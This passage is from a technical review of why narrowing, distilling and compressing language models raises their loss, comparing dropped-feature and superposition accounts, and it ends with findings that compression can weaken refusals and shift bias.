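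Sarkar and Deka tested longer training only at width 128, where another 10,000 steps lowered the student's loss by 2.8%. They therefore describe the reported floors as conservative upper bounds. They also ran a second seed at this width, and the two results differed by 0.24%. Neither check rules out a large training effect at width 1,024. The learning rate also decayed towards the end of each run, so a loss curve could flatten even if a longer run would have continued to improve.

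The experiment also cannot show whether a narrow student fails because too few features fit in its activation vectors or because it has too few weights to compute them. All five students have 24 layers, and their feed-forward layers are four times as wide as their activation vectors, so the number of parameters outside the embeddings is proportional to m². Any power law in width is therefore also a power law in this parameter count, with half the exponent.

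### Distillation at larger scale

A much larger study related the student's loss to model size without measuring features. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. It predicts the student's loss on real text from the teacher's loss L_T, the student's parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

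student loss = L_T + G · (A/N^0.321 + B/D^0.637)^0.764.

A and B are constants, and G depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would do with ordinary training. The formula fits the runs to within about 1%.

The formula supports the idea of a loss floor that depends on size, because the term with N remains even with unlimited tokens. If the student is much weaker than its teacher, G changes little, and the gap to the teacher's loss falls roughly as N^−0.25. With the best choice of teacher, the floor is about the same as for ordinary training on text, so it seems to reflect the student's own limits rather than a difficulty specific to distillation.

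But the results do not support a large baseline for a student as big as its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student larger than its teacher matched the teacher's loss, given enough tokens. These runs used at least 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the Pythia students were trained on. Such a student could even reach a lower loss than its teacher before further training brought its loss back up to the teacher's.

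Sarkar and Deka say that the floor persists across training objectives, but they report results for only one. In the larger study, changing the objective by reversing the direction of the KL divergence substantially raised the loss of a student with 546 million parameters, from 2.42 to 2.70 nats. Temperatures above 3 also worsened results, particularly for small students. A plateau in one training run is therefore not necessarily the lowest loss a student of that width can reach.

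Busbridge and colleagues also found a capacity gap, in which improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. A tail sum alone does not predict this. If the student keeps the same top features, extra features in the teacher should increase the difference between the two models without worsening the student's predictions of real text.

Busbridge and colleagues illustrate this with a solvable model of kernel regression. The target function is a weighted sum of ranked patterns. The teacher can learn only the first few, and the student can learn even fewer. With no other limits, the student's squared error is a tail sum, the sum of the squared weights of the patterns it cannot learn, and a stronger teacher does not increase it. They then limit the overall size of the functions that both models can learn. A teacher that learns additional patterns has to shrink the ones it already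 has, and the student copies the shrunken versions. The student's error is then higher than the tail sum, even though it can learn the same patterns as before.

This study also varies width and parameter count together, with width fixed at 128 times the number of layers in all its models. The parameter count outside the embeddings is therefore roughly proportional to m³, while in the Pythia students that count is proportional to m². Comparing the two studies could in principle show whether width or parameter count gives the more consistent exponent, but their training lengths and loss measures differ too much.

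### Predicting damage from singular values

Low-rank compression avoids some of these problems because it starts from trained weights. It replaces a weight matrix with two thinner ones, and the smallest possible error in that layer's output equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. The remaining question is whether the errors in individual layers predict the damage to the whole model.

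Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested this on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The study covered four compression methods. One simply truncates the weight matrices, while the others also use recorded activations. Xu compared 42 hand-written formulas and 20 found by an automated search, using two main summaries of the singular values σᵢ of the weight matrices. One is the stable rank,

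(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

and the other is the entropy-based effective rank that Wang and colleagues used for activations. If squared singular values follow a power law, stable rank is the total importance divided by the importance of the first direction. For 4,096 directions it would be about 126 for β = 0.5, 8.9 for β = 1 and 1.6 for β = 2.

Stable rank predicted the loss of accuracy better than effective rank did, and the best formula multiplied it by the share of parameters retained. Xu tested each formula by leaving out one compressed model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. For ASVD, a method that rescales weights according to typical activations before truncating them, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.890 when only attention layers were compressed and 0.839 when only feed-forward layers were. Averaged over the four methods, the best formulas containing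 stable rank had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for effective rank. But formulas containing the retained share reached 0.72, and the best formula contains both, so the advantage of stable rank may be small.

The correlations are probably too optimistic. Each of the two ASVD results uses only 16 compressed models, and the best of dozens of formulas will fit 16 points well partly by luck. Leaving out one point at a time does not correct for that choice. Xu acknowledges that the study includes no comparison with a straight line in the retained share alone and no test on a model family not used for fitting.

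Predicting perplexity was much harder. The best correlation across all layer types was 0.093, although one method reached 0.736 for feed-forward layers. This is a serious weakness here because perplexity is a direct function of the loss that a tail sum should predict, whereas task accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first.

Xu's explanation of the winning product is also doubtful. It describes the product as the aggressiveness of the compression multiplied by how hard the matrix is to compress. But the first factor is the share of parameters retained, which is higher when compression is milder. Retaining more parameters should reduce the damage, while a flatter spectrum should increase it, so there is no clear reason to multiply the two.

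The theoretical support is a bound stating that a rank-k approximation loses at least a share

1 − k / (stable rank)

of the squared weights. Under Zipf's law with 4,096 directions, this is negative for any k above 8, so it gives no information at the ranks engineers use. The actual tail sum at k = 2,048 would be 7.8%. Stable rank depends on the first singular value and the total, but damage depends on how the total is spread beyond rank k.

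Entropy measures do seem to predict the error within a layer. In *SigmaScale*, Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) trained scaling factors that make weight matrices easier to truncate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the singular values correlated with the output error of the same layer at 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the type of weight matrix. But both fell during training, which would produce a correlation even without a close causal link.

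The whole model's loss grew much faster than a Zipf tail would suggest. After compression and further training, perplexity rose from 7.21 to 8.95 with 90% of the parameters retained, to 18.48 with 75% and to 138.63 with 50%. Measured in nats of loss, the increase at 50% is nearly 14 times the increase at 90%. For a square matrix of width 4,096, retaining 90% of the parameters means a rank of about 1,843, and retaining 50% means a rank of 1,024. Under Zipf's law, the tail sum would be only 74% larger at the lower rank. This comparison is rough because Lavrinovics and colleagues allowed different ranks in different layers. The faster growth may well come from errors compounding from one layer to the next.

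Layers also differ in how much their errors matter. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Swift-SVD*) found that the layers of Mistral-7B most important to the whole model tended to have the lowest effective rank. Low effective rank suggests that a layer is easy to compress, but errors in these layers do more harm. Qi and colleagues therefore divided the available rank among layers by combining each layer's error with a separate measure of its importance. They tried 11 weightings of the two on validation data and kept the best one.

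### Separating width from parameter count

An experiment could change the width while holding the parameter count fixed. A Pythia layer of width m with a feed-forward part of width f has 4m² + 2mf parameters, not counting embeddings and a few minor terms. Making the feed-forward part narrower as m grows keeps this number constant. The table describes three possible students with 24 layers each. The predictions assume the same short training as in the original experiment.

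| Width m | Feed-forward width f | Parameters outside embeddings | Loss if the fitted tail-sum formula is right | Loss if only parameter count matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5,632 | 75.5M | 0.98 | about 0.73 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 75.5M | 0.72 | about 0.73 |
| 768 | 512 | 75.5M | 0.64 | about 0.73 |

The embeddings would still grow with width. They would be nearly the same size if every student had a 256-dimensional embedding, with a small matrix to convert it to width m and another to convert back before the output.

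An unusually narrow feed-forward part could be inefficient in itself, so a second series should keep m at 512 and increase f from 512 to 2,048 and then 5,120, which would double the parameter count outside the embeddings at each step. The tail-sum formula predicts the same loss for all three models, while the power law in total parameters predicts a fall from about 0.85 to 0.68 nats.

Researchers would need to train each student on several token counts, scaled to its size, to estimate where its loss levels off. The most useful control is a student with the teacher's exact architecture. If this student's loss keeps falling towards zero with more tokens, the constant baseline is a result of short training, and researchers would have to refit the width-dependent part without that baseline.

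## Loss when features overlap instead of being dropped

The tail sum assumes that a network keeps some features and drops the rest. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues propose that language models instead keep all their features and let them overlap. Narrowing a layer then increases interference between features, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the layer's width, unless importance falls steeply with rank. If this account is right, the importance exponent β is a poor predictor of how much narrowing a network raises its loss.

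### A toy model with adjustable superposition

Liu and colleagues adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses feature values into m dimensions and then reconstructs them through a ReLU. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and, when active, has a random value between 0 and 2. Every feature has the same weight in the squared error, so a feature's importance depends only on how often it is active. In most experiments, an average of one feature is active per input.

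The data normally determines how much superposition a trained network has. To control superposition independently of the data, the team used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Strong decay shrinks a rare feature's vector almost to zero, because keeping the feature lowers the error too little to offset the shrinkage. The team also used negative decay, which pulls every feature's vector towards length one, however rare the feature is.

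In networks with 1,000 features and m dimensions, where m ranged from 10 to 100, most feature vectors had a length near 0 or near 1, so the team counted a feature as kept if its vector was longer than 0.5. Strong positive weight decay left roughly m features (weak superposition), while negative weight decay kept nearly all 1,000 (strong superposition).

With weak superposition, the loss closely matched the tail sum, which here is the total frequency of the dropped features times 4/3, the mean square of an active value. The loss was slightly higher than this sum because the networks did not keep exactly the most frequent features. In the nine settings closest to the ideal case, where the top m features have perpendicular directions, the loss fell with an exponent close to β − 1.

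The team also trained larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, on feature frequencies that followed a power law, decayed exponentially or declined linearly. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only for the power-law frequencies. With strong superposition, it did so for all three, with similar exponents of 1.0 for the power law with β = 1.2, 1.01 for exponential decay and 0.89 for the linear decline. For β = 1.2, the tail sum would give an exponent of only 0.2.

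### Why interference falls as 1/m

The exponent of 1 comes from how much directions have to overlap in a limited space. Suppose F features have directions of length one in m dimensions, and consider the F × F table of their overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ. Every diagonal entry is 1, and the table's rank is at most m. By the rank inequality used earlier for linear readouts, the squares of all the entries add up to at least F²/m. Subtracting the F diagonal entries and dividing by the F(F − 1) others gives the smallest possible average squared overlap:

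(F − m) / (m(F − 1)).

This minimum is about 1/m when F is much larger than m. Random directions come close to it, as in the earlier calculation for Pythia-410M.

An active feature with value v therefore changes every other readout by about v/√m, up or down. The network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a constant of order 1/√m from each readout before the ReLU. Some inactive features still have a positive readout, and the subtraction makes the active feature's readout too low. Both errors are of order 1/√m, so the squared error is of order 1/m.

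A feature's frequency has little effect in this argument, because a rare feature, when active, interferes with the other readouts about as much as a common one does, and the average number of active features is fixed.

### When importance falls steeply

At most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has the same, smallest possible overlap. In the trained networks with strong superposition, about m²/2 features had vectors longer than one, and their average squared overlap was close to the minimum. The other, rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more.

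If the overlaps among these rarer features do not shrink as the layer widens, their contribution to the loss is a tail sum that starts at rank m²/2. It falls as

(m²)^(−(β−1)) = m^(−2(β−1)).

Liu and colleagues found that the measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(β − 1), so it stays near 1 until β reaches 1.5.

It is surprising that the loss follows the larger exponent. When two errors add up, the one that falls more slowly should dominate in wide networks, so the total should follow the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts error between the two groups so that the total falls faster, but they present the rule as an observation and cannot derive it. The rule also held less well in a second set of networks, whose widths of 50 to 150 were large enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features. There, the exponent was still about 1 for β below 1.5, but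 above that it rose more slowly than 2(β − 1).

### What halving the width does

The two accounts give very different predictions at the exponents researchers have measured for language models. The table shows the factor by which halving the width multiplies the extra loss, assuming a long list of features.

| β | Exponent if features are dropped | Loss after halving | Exponent if features overlap | Loss after halving |
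|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | × 1.15 | 1 | × 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | 1 | × 2 |
| 2 | 1 | × 2 | 2 | × 4 |

At β = 1.2, halving the width raises the loss by about 15% if the network drops features and doubles it if they overlap.

This difference remains when the first account allows superposition. If a layer keeps c features per dimension, k is cm, and the tail sum is proportional to (cm)^(−(β−1)). The factor c^(−(β−1)) is the same at every width. At β = 1.2, the 27 features per dimension that Sarkar and Deka estimated for Pythia-410M would give about half the loss of one feature per dimension, but halving the width would still raise the loss by 15%. The exponent changes only if c depends on width.

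The contrast is smaller for a short list of features. If 3,000 of 30,000 features fit and β is 1.2, halving the width raises the tail sum by 40%.

### The check on language models

To test the theory on real models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. The last matrix of a language model, called the head, contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final activation vector. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is far larger than the width of any of the models, so the token vectors have to overlap.

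The team examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Token frequencies had a β close to 1, for which the rule predicts a loss exponent of 1. Every token had a nonzero vector, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the values were too noisy to fit a line.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

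loss = C / m^a + constant.

The fit used the same C and exponent a for all models, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, converting a published exponent for parameter count into one for width gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

An exponent of 0.91 is hard to explain with a long tail sum, because β would have to be 1.91. That is well above the values near 1 for tokens and above most published values for latents and principal directions.

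The measurements of the head are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues object that the comparison depends on treating tokens as features and leaves out the intermediate layers. Those layers also represent properties such as the subject of a text, and there may be far more such properties than tokens. A matrix of random vectors would also have the 1/m overlaps, so they do not show that training produced a special arrangement.

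A matching exponent also does not identify the mechanism. Liu and colleagues cite another theory, which does not require features to overlap, in which the loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation.

### Separating width from depth

In all four families, wider models tend to have more layers, so some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attributed to width could come from depth. They acknowledged this and suggested that the loss from limited depth might fall at a similar rate.

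Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two effects. They first estimated the loss that each Pythia model would reach with unlimited training. For the six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they then fitted

loss = A/m + B/ℓ + L₀,

where ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that remains in an infinitely large model. They attribute the second term to layers that perform similar computations, so that their errors partly average out. The formula fitted the Pythia models well, and a version with a term for the amount of training data fitted the Chinchilla models.

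Liu and Gore fixed both exponents at 1 in advance, so these fits show only that an exponent of 1 is compatible with the data. The Pythia fit also has three constants for only six models, and Liu and Gore consider its evidence on width and depth less conclusive than their evidence on training time. When depth is exactly proportional to width across a model family, a fit cannot separate the width and depth terms, which is why they could not estimate A and B individually for the Farseer models.

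### Overlap with a linear readout

Overlap alone does not guarantee a loss proportional to 1/m. In Enoch and Dohmatob's bigram model, every token has a fixed random vector of m numbers, and training adjusts only the matrix that converts the current token's vector into a prediction of the next token. The vectors overlap and are about equally long, yet for β above 1 the excess loss falls as m^(−(β−1)), as it does when features are dropped.

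The formula behind this result resembles the division of capacity in earlier sections. On average, token i has a share

pᵢ / (pᵢ + ν)

of a dimension, where pᵢ is its frequency and ν is the number that makes the shares add up to m. The share is close to 1 for tokens much more frequent than ν and close to zero for much rarer ones. With enough training data, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of each token's frequency times the share it lacks. The trained matrix thus serves the frequent tokens at the expense of the rare ones, even though every token has a vector.

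At β = 1, the loss depends only logarithmically on width. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, solving the equation for ν shows that halving the width from 1,024 to 512 raises the excess loss by about 15%. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents slightly below 1: 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText. For such exponents, their theory predicts that when the vocabulary is very large, widening the layer has almost no effect until the width is a substantial fraction of the vocabulary size.

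The important difference from Liu and colleagues' toy model is probably that Enoch and Dohmatob use a linear readout, which cannot cut off small amounts of interference as a ReLU can. In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, overlap likewise helped only with a ReLU. Language models have nonlinear readouts. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual loss on next-token probabilities also depends on squared overlaps, but their calculation assumes that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's vector.

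### Training speed

Overlap may also change how quickly a network learns features of different importance. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that must multiply each of 1,024 features by its own fixed factor. The frequency of feature i falls as i^(−a) and its factor as i^(−b). Because the error is squared, the feature's importance for the loss falls as i^(−β), where β = a + 2b.

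Without superposition, the network learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to its frequency. After training time t, it has learned features up to a rank of about t^(1/a). The remaining loss is the tail sum beyond that rank, which falls as

t^(−(β−1)/a).

If all factors are equal, b is 0 and the exponent is (β − 1)/β, which is also the exponent for training data in the quantization model. For β = 1.1, it is only 0.09.

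Chen and colleagues then compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions using fixed random directions. In the middle of training, the loss now fell roughly as 1/t for every combination of a and b they tried. The random directions mix common and rare features, so the network learns all of them at similar speeds. The advantage is temporary because the compressed network eventually reaches a loss floor that the full-width network does not have.

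Chen and colleagues can explain why the speeds become similar, but not why the exponent is 1. The exponent of 1 appeared only in networks with a ReLU and adjustable constants. Their full-width network lacked these, so it differs from the others in its readout as well as in the amount of overlap. They also showed that an exponentially decaying importance curve gives roughly 1/t without any overlap, so a loss that falls as 1/t is not a reliable sign of overlap.

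The final loss supports the overlap account more directly. With β = 1.1, it fell with width m to the power −1.30 ± 0.01, so halving the width would multiply the loss by about 2.5. This is steeper than 1/m, but dropping features would give an exponent of only −0.1. Because the fixed random directions force the network to keep every feature, the experiment does not show whether it would do so otherwise.

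### From dropping to overlapping

A network may drop features when it is narrow and keep all of them when it is wide. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found this transition in toy models with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with substantial vectors and a group with vectors near zero, although all were equally important. As width increased, the second group shrank until every feature had a substantial vector. Even the narrow networks kept more features than they had dimensions.

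The transition follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while keeping it causes interference that decreases with width. The costs become comparable at a critical width of order

a ln(F/a),

where a is now the average number of active features. This is the expression that Sarkar and Deka used to estimate the width at which all features fit. Well below the critical width, the loss changes little with width and is proportional to a. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly as a². The second result agrees with the formula that Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, derived for large networks with equally frequent features.

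When Guo and colleagues made feature frequency fall with rank, the networks kept the most frequent features first, and the critical width increased. They tested only moderately unequal frequencies, with an exponent of 0.2 in their main examples, so it is unclear where the transition would be for a language model with β near 1.

Sarkar and Deka's estimate for layer 12 of Pythia-410M was close to the layer's width, but the theory doesn't determine a constant factor, so the layer could be on either side of the transition. Guo and colleagues consider Sarkar and Deka's distillation results consistent with features being dropped below the critical width. The five losses in those results also fit an overlap formula, 106/m + 0.52, with an R² of 0.98, only slightly below the tail sum's 0.993.

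### How to distinguish the two accounts

The most direct test would vary the importance curve by training models of several widths, all with the same depth, on artificial data with β = 1.1 and again with β = 1.4. If the models drop features from a long list, the loss exponents for width should be about 0.1 and 0.4. If the features overlap, both exponents should be about 1. Keeping the depth fixed would also remove the main ambiguity in comparing existing language models.

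The shape of the loss curve could also help distinguish overlap from dropped features. With a finite list and β = 1, the tail sum has a local exponent of 1/ln(F/k), which equals 1 when 37% of the features fit. A narrow range of widths around that point would look like overlap. In a layer one sixteenth as wide, however, the exponent would be only 0.27, while overlap predicts about 1 throughout. Fits to language models include an unknown constant for the lowest possible loss, which can hide this change in exponent, so the test works best on artificial data where that constant is known.

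A third test would measure the error on individual features, because overlap adds noise even to the readouts of common features, while dropping removes the rare features and leaves the common ones intact. The small models of Pan and colleagues learned only the common facts, which is consistent with dropping. But a model stores facts in its weights, and the limit on how many facts the weights can store may differ from the limit on how many features fit in an activation vector.

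Researchers could also vary how many features are active at once. According to Guo and colleagues, doubling that number should double the loss when most features are dropped and roughly quadruple it when all of them overlap. This test needs many active features, because Liu and colleagues found that with only about one to seven active on average, the loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features even with strong superposition.

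A small experiment suggests that narrow language models may both drop some features and overlap the ones they keep. It compared four eight-layer models with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 768, using a sparse autoencoder with 24,768 latents for each. The wider models had more features, as expected if narrow models drop some. They also had a lower loss when every model was limited to the same number of features. This might reflect less interference between features, but it could also be because wider models have more weights to process the features they keep.

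## What is lost with the low-ranked features

Suppose ordinary text calls for a particular fact once per million tokens. A model that has learned the fact gives the right token a probability near 1, while a model that hasn't gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Without the fact, the model almost always answers questions about it incorrectly, and its loss on that token is 6.9 nats higher, but its average loss over all text rises by only 0.000007 nats. The model would have to lose nearly 10,000 such facts before the average rose by 0.066 nats, the gap in loss between the two widest students of Pythia-410M.

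Average loss weights each fact by how often it comes up in ordinary text, but a model's users may need facts in very different proportions. With 30,000 facts and β = 1.2, a model that keeps only the 3,000 most common facts loses 7.5% of the total importance, but it would fail 90% of the questions on a test with one question per fact.

### Probes for broad concepts

Sarkar and Deka used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property of a text from a network's activations, to examine what their students had kept. The six properties were whether a text was a question, was in French, contained code, was about sports, was a legal text or was a medical text. For each property, they collected 2,000 texts that had it and 2,000 that did not. They averaged the activation vectors at layer 12 over each text, trained the probe on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

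By Sarkar and Deka's theory, the student of width 128 has lost 88% of the teacher's features. The probes still worked about as well on this student as on the teacher, with a mean change of 1.27 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for sports (96.5% to 94.1%), fell slightly for French (99.4% to 98.9%), and rose for code (84.0% to 86.9%). Sarkar and Deka suggest that such shifts reflect a reallocation of capacity, but with only 800 test texts per probe, much of the variation could be chance.

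They conclude that the student's loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features, each with a tiny effect. In their view, hundreds of latents support each broad subject, and enough survive for a probe to detect it. The results fit this explanation, but none of the six probes tests for a feature that should be missing. The results would probably look the same if the student had kept every feature in overlapping directions, because six probes need at most six of the 128 dimensions. Averaging over a whole text also makes broad subjects easier to detect, since evidence from many tokens adds up.

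A direct test would select teacher latents on both sides of the predicted cutoff at rank 3,446 and train probes on the student's activations to detect when each latent fires. If the student drops low-ranked features, probe accuracy should fall sharply near the cutoff. Sarkar and Deka leave this test to future work.

### Recall of rare facts

Tests of factual recall come closer to measuring the loss of low-ranked features. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1.

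The first author co-founded the checking service and has a financial interest in it. The other four compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94.4% agreement. The service never marked an invented reference as real.

For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the team fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fit has an R² of 0.60. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation, and topic size explains another 18%. The table shows the quality the formula predicts.

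| Parameters | 32 publications | 10,000 publications | 1.2 million publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

By this formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest models often repeated a common reference instead. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different publication years.

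Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold rule in which facts overlap and the rare ones still become unusable. Each fact has its own direction, and its signal is stronger the more often it occurs in the training data. The model recalls a fact only if the signal exceeds the typical interference, which is about 1/√n in n effective dimensions. If signal strength is proportional to frequency, and frequency falls as i^(−β), the last fact the model can recall has rank k, where

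k^(−β) ∝ n^(−1/2), so k ∝ n^(1/(2β)).

The measured β for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, is 1.23. The exponent for k is then 0.41, so doubling the effective dimensions would increase the number of recalled facts by only a third. If this rule is right, a network that keeps a direction for every fact can still fail on the rare ones.

The fit supports the rule only weakly, because almost any theory in which larger models store rarer facts predicts a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a convenient link and did not derive it. The exponent also varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics, so one power law does not describe the whole list. The references were whichever ones the models produced, which favours broad topics because they have more famous papers.

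Pan and colleagues' experiments with synthetic facts avoid some of these problems because the team controlled how often each fact appeared. For a model with 7.2 million parameters, the cutoff was 508 occurrences. Pan and colleagues explain such cutoffs by treating a language model as a compressor, which gains most from patterns that come up often. The model therefore learns grammar first, then common facts, and rare facts last. In their theory, the error due to grammar falls roughly as 1/N after N training sentences, while the error due to facts falls more slowly, at the rate the quantization model also predicts (N^(−1/3) for β = 1.5).

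A similar cutoff appeared in models trained on web text. Smaller models could not answer questions about rarely mentioned subjects in PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and larger models could handle rarer subjects than the smaller models could.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders also have a frequency cutoff. Michaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, which found that autoencoders learn latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency. An autoencoder therefore needs a larger dictionary, meaning more latents, to have a separate latent for a rarer concept.

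In the simplest case, N latents cover the N most frequent concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to N^(−β). With β = 1.5, a dictionary ten times as large reaches concepts 32 times rarer. The gain is smaller if common features with several dimensions take up most of the new latents. The lowest frequency covered then falls as N^(−(1+c)) in the formula of Michaud and colleagues, where c is the power-law exponent for how fast a feature's error falls as it gets more latents. With c = 0.05, the same tenfold increase reaches concepts only 11 times rarer.

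Because a missing latent may only mean that the dictionary is too small, sparse autoencoders cannot reliably list what a compressed model has lost.

### Compression and rare knowledge

Engineers often compress models without narrowing their layers. Besides pruning, they use quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits and so introduces rounding errors. Experiments with either method can show whether rare knowledge is damaged more than a small change in average loss suggests, although they don't test the tail sum directly.

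*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 quantized models could define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At the strongest compression tested, usually about 2.6 bits per weight, the eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters defined 20–67% fewer words correctly than before. Most models above 3 billion parameters lost 14% or less, though three became unusable. All eight small models lost more on rare words than on common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

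After quantization, some models kept using words they could no longer define. One no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word but still wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". Perplexity was a poor measure of how many definitions a model lost. It rose by similar amounts in Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7%), but Granite lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and Qwen lost only 3.6%.

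Rounding activations has a similar effect on facts. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested four models on questions they had to answer from memory. With well-tuned 4-bit activations, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. On questions that none of the other three could answer, each model lost 43–51% of its correct answers. On questions that all the others could answer, three models lost 6–9% and the fourth lost 19%. The number of models that can answer a question is only a rough measure of the fact's frequency, but it predicted losses better than the model's own confidence did.

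Random noise of the same size as the rounding error also removed mostly rare facts, as expected if facts are lost when their signal is below a threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, the noise and one version of the rounding gave almost the same perplexity, 8.94 and 8.84. But of the 777 questions the original model answered correctly, the noisy model failed 506 and the quantized model failed 227. Perplexity was still useful for comparing quantization settings within a model, since it correctly ranked 33 of 34 pairs by how much factual accuracy they lost.

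Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern for rare facts. They applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, accuracy fell by a larger share on popular subjects than on obscure ones in almost every case. The gap was small for 4-bit quantization and much larger for some kinds of pruning. The order was less consistent on a second set of questions.

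Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. Suppose a model answers 45% of popular questions and 15% of obscure ones correctly, and guessing accounts for 10 percentage points of each score. If compression removes 40% of the popular knowledge and 60% of the obscure knowledge but leaves guessing intact, accuracy falls to 31% and 12%. The model keeps 80% of its accuracy on obscure questions and only 69% on popular ones, even though it lost a larger share of its obscure knowledge. Wu and colleagues also measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which may differ from how often a subject appears in training text.

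Studies using sparse autoencoders also give little reason to think that rare features are especially fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared latents' activations before and after rounding a model's weights. Rounding Gemma-2-2B's weights to 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.6%, but the activations of 18.7% of the latents no longer closely matched the originals. Rarer latents were no more fragile once Duan accounted for the size of their activations, and an earlier pruning study found that rare latents survived better than frequent ones.

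Maximum activation was the best single predictor of survival. With 6-bit weights, 92% of the latents in the top quarter by maximum activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. So a feature's strength may matter more than its frequency, in which case rare facts would be fragile only if they are also weakly represented. But Duan included only latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, and a fact that comes up once per million tokens is at least 1,000 times rarer than that.

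There is less evidence about distillation. *UniComp* (2026) compares it with pruning and quantization and reports that compressed models generally retained knowledge better than the other abilities it measured. An average over many knowledge questions could still hide the loss of the rarest facts.

### Refusals and other rarely needed behaviour

Ordinary text seldom requires a model to refuse a harmful request, so ranking features by average loss would probably place those behind refusals low. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) cites earlier work that links refusal to a single direction in the residual stream. It also cites work in which pruning and quantization changed toxicity and bias while perplexity stayed about the same.

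The damage depends on the compression method. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning weakened refusals in models that process images and text, with a sharp change between 30% and 50% of weights removed, while quantization to 4 bits preserved refusals better. At 50% pruning, many answers were incoherent, so the damage was not specific to refusal. Disabling 30 components that seemed critical for refusal had no more effect than disabling random ones, which suggests that refusal does not depend on a few parts that compression could remove. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) also cites evidence that pruning often harms safety training more than quantization does.

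*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization switched 5–13.6% of answers between correct and incorrect while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.
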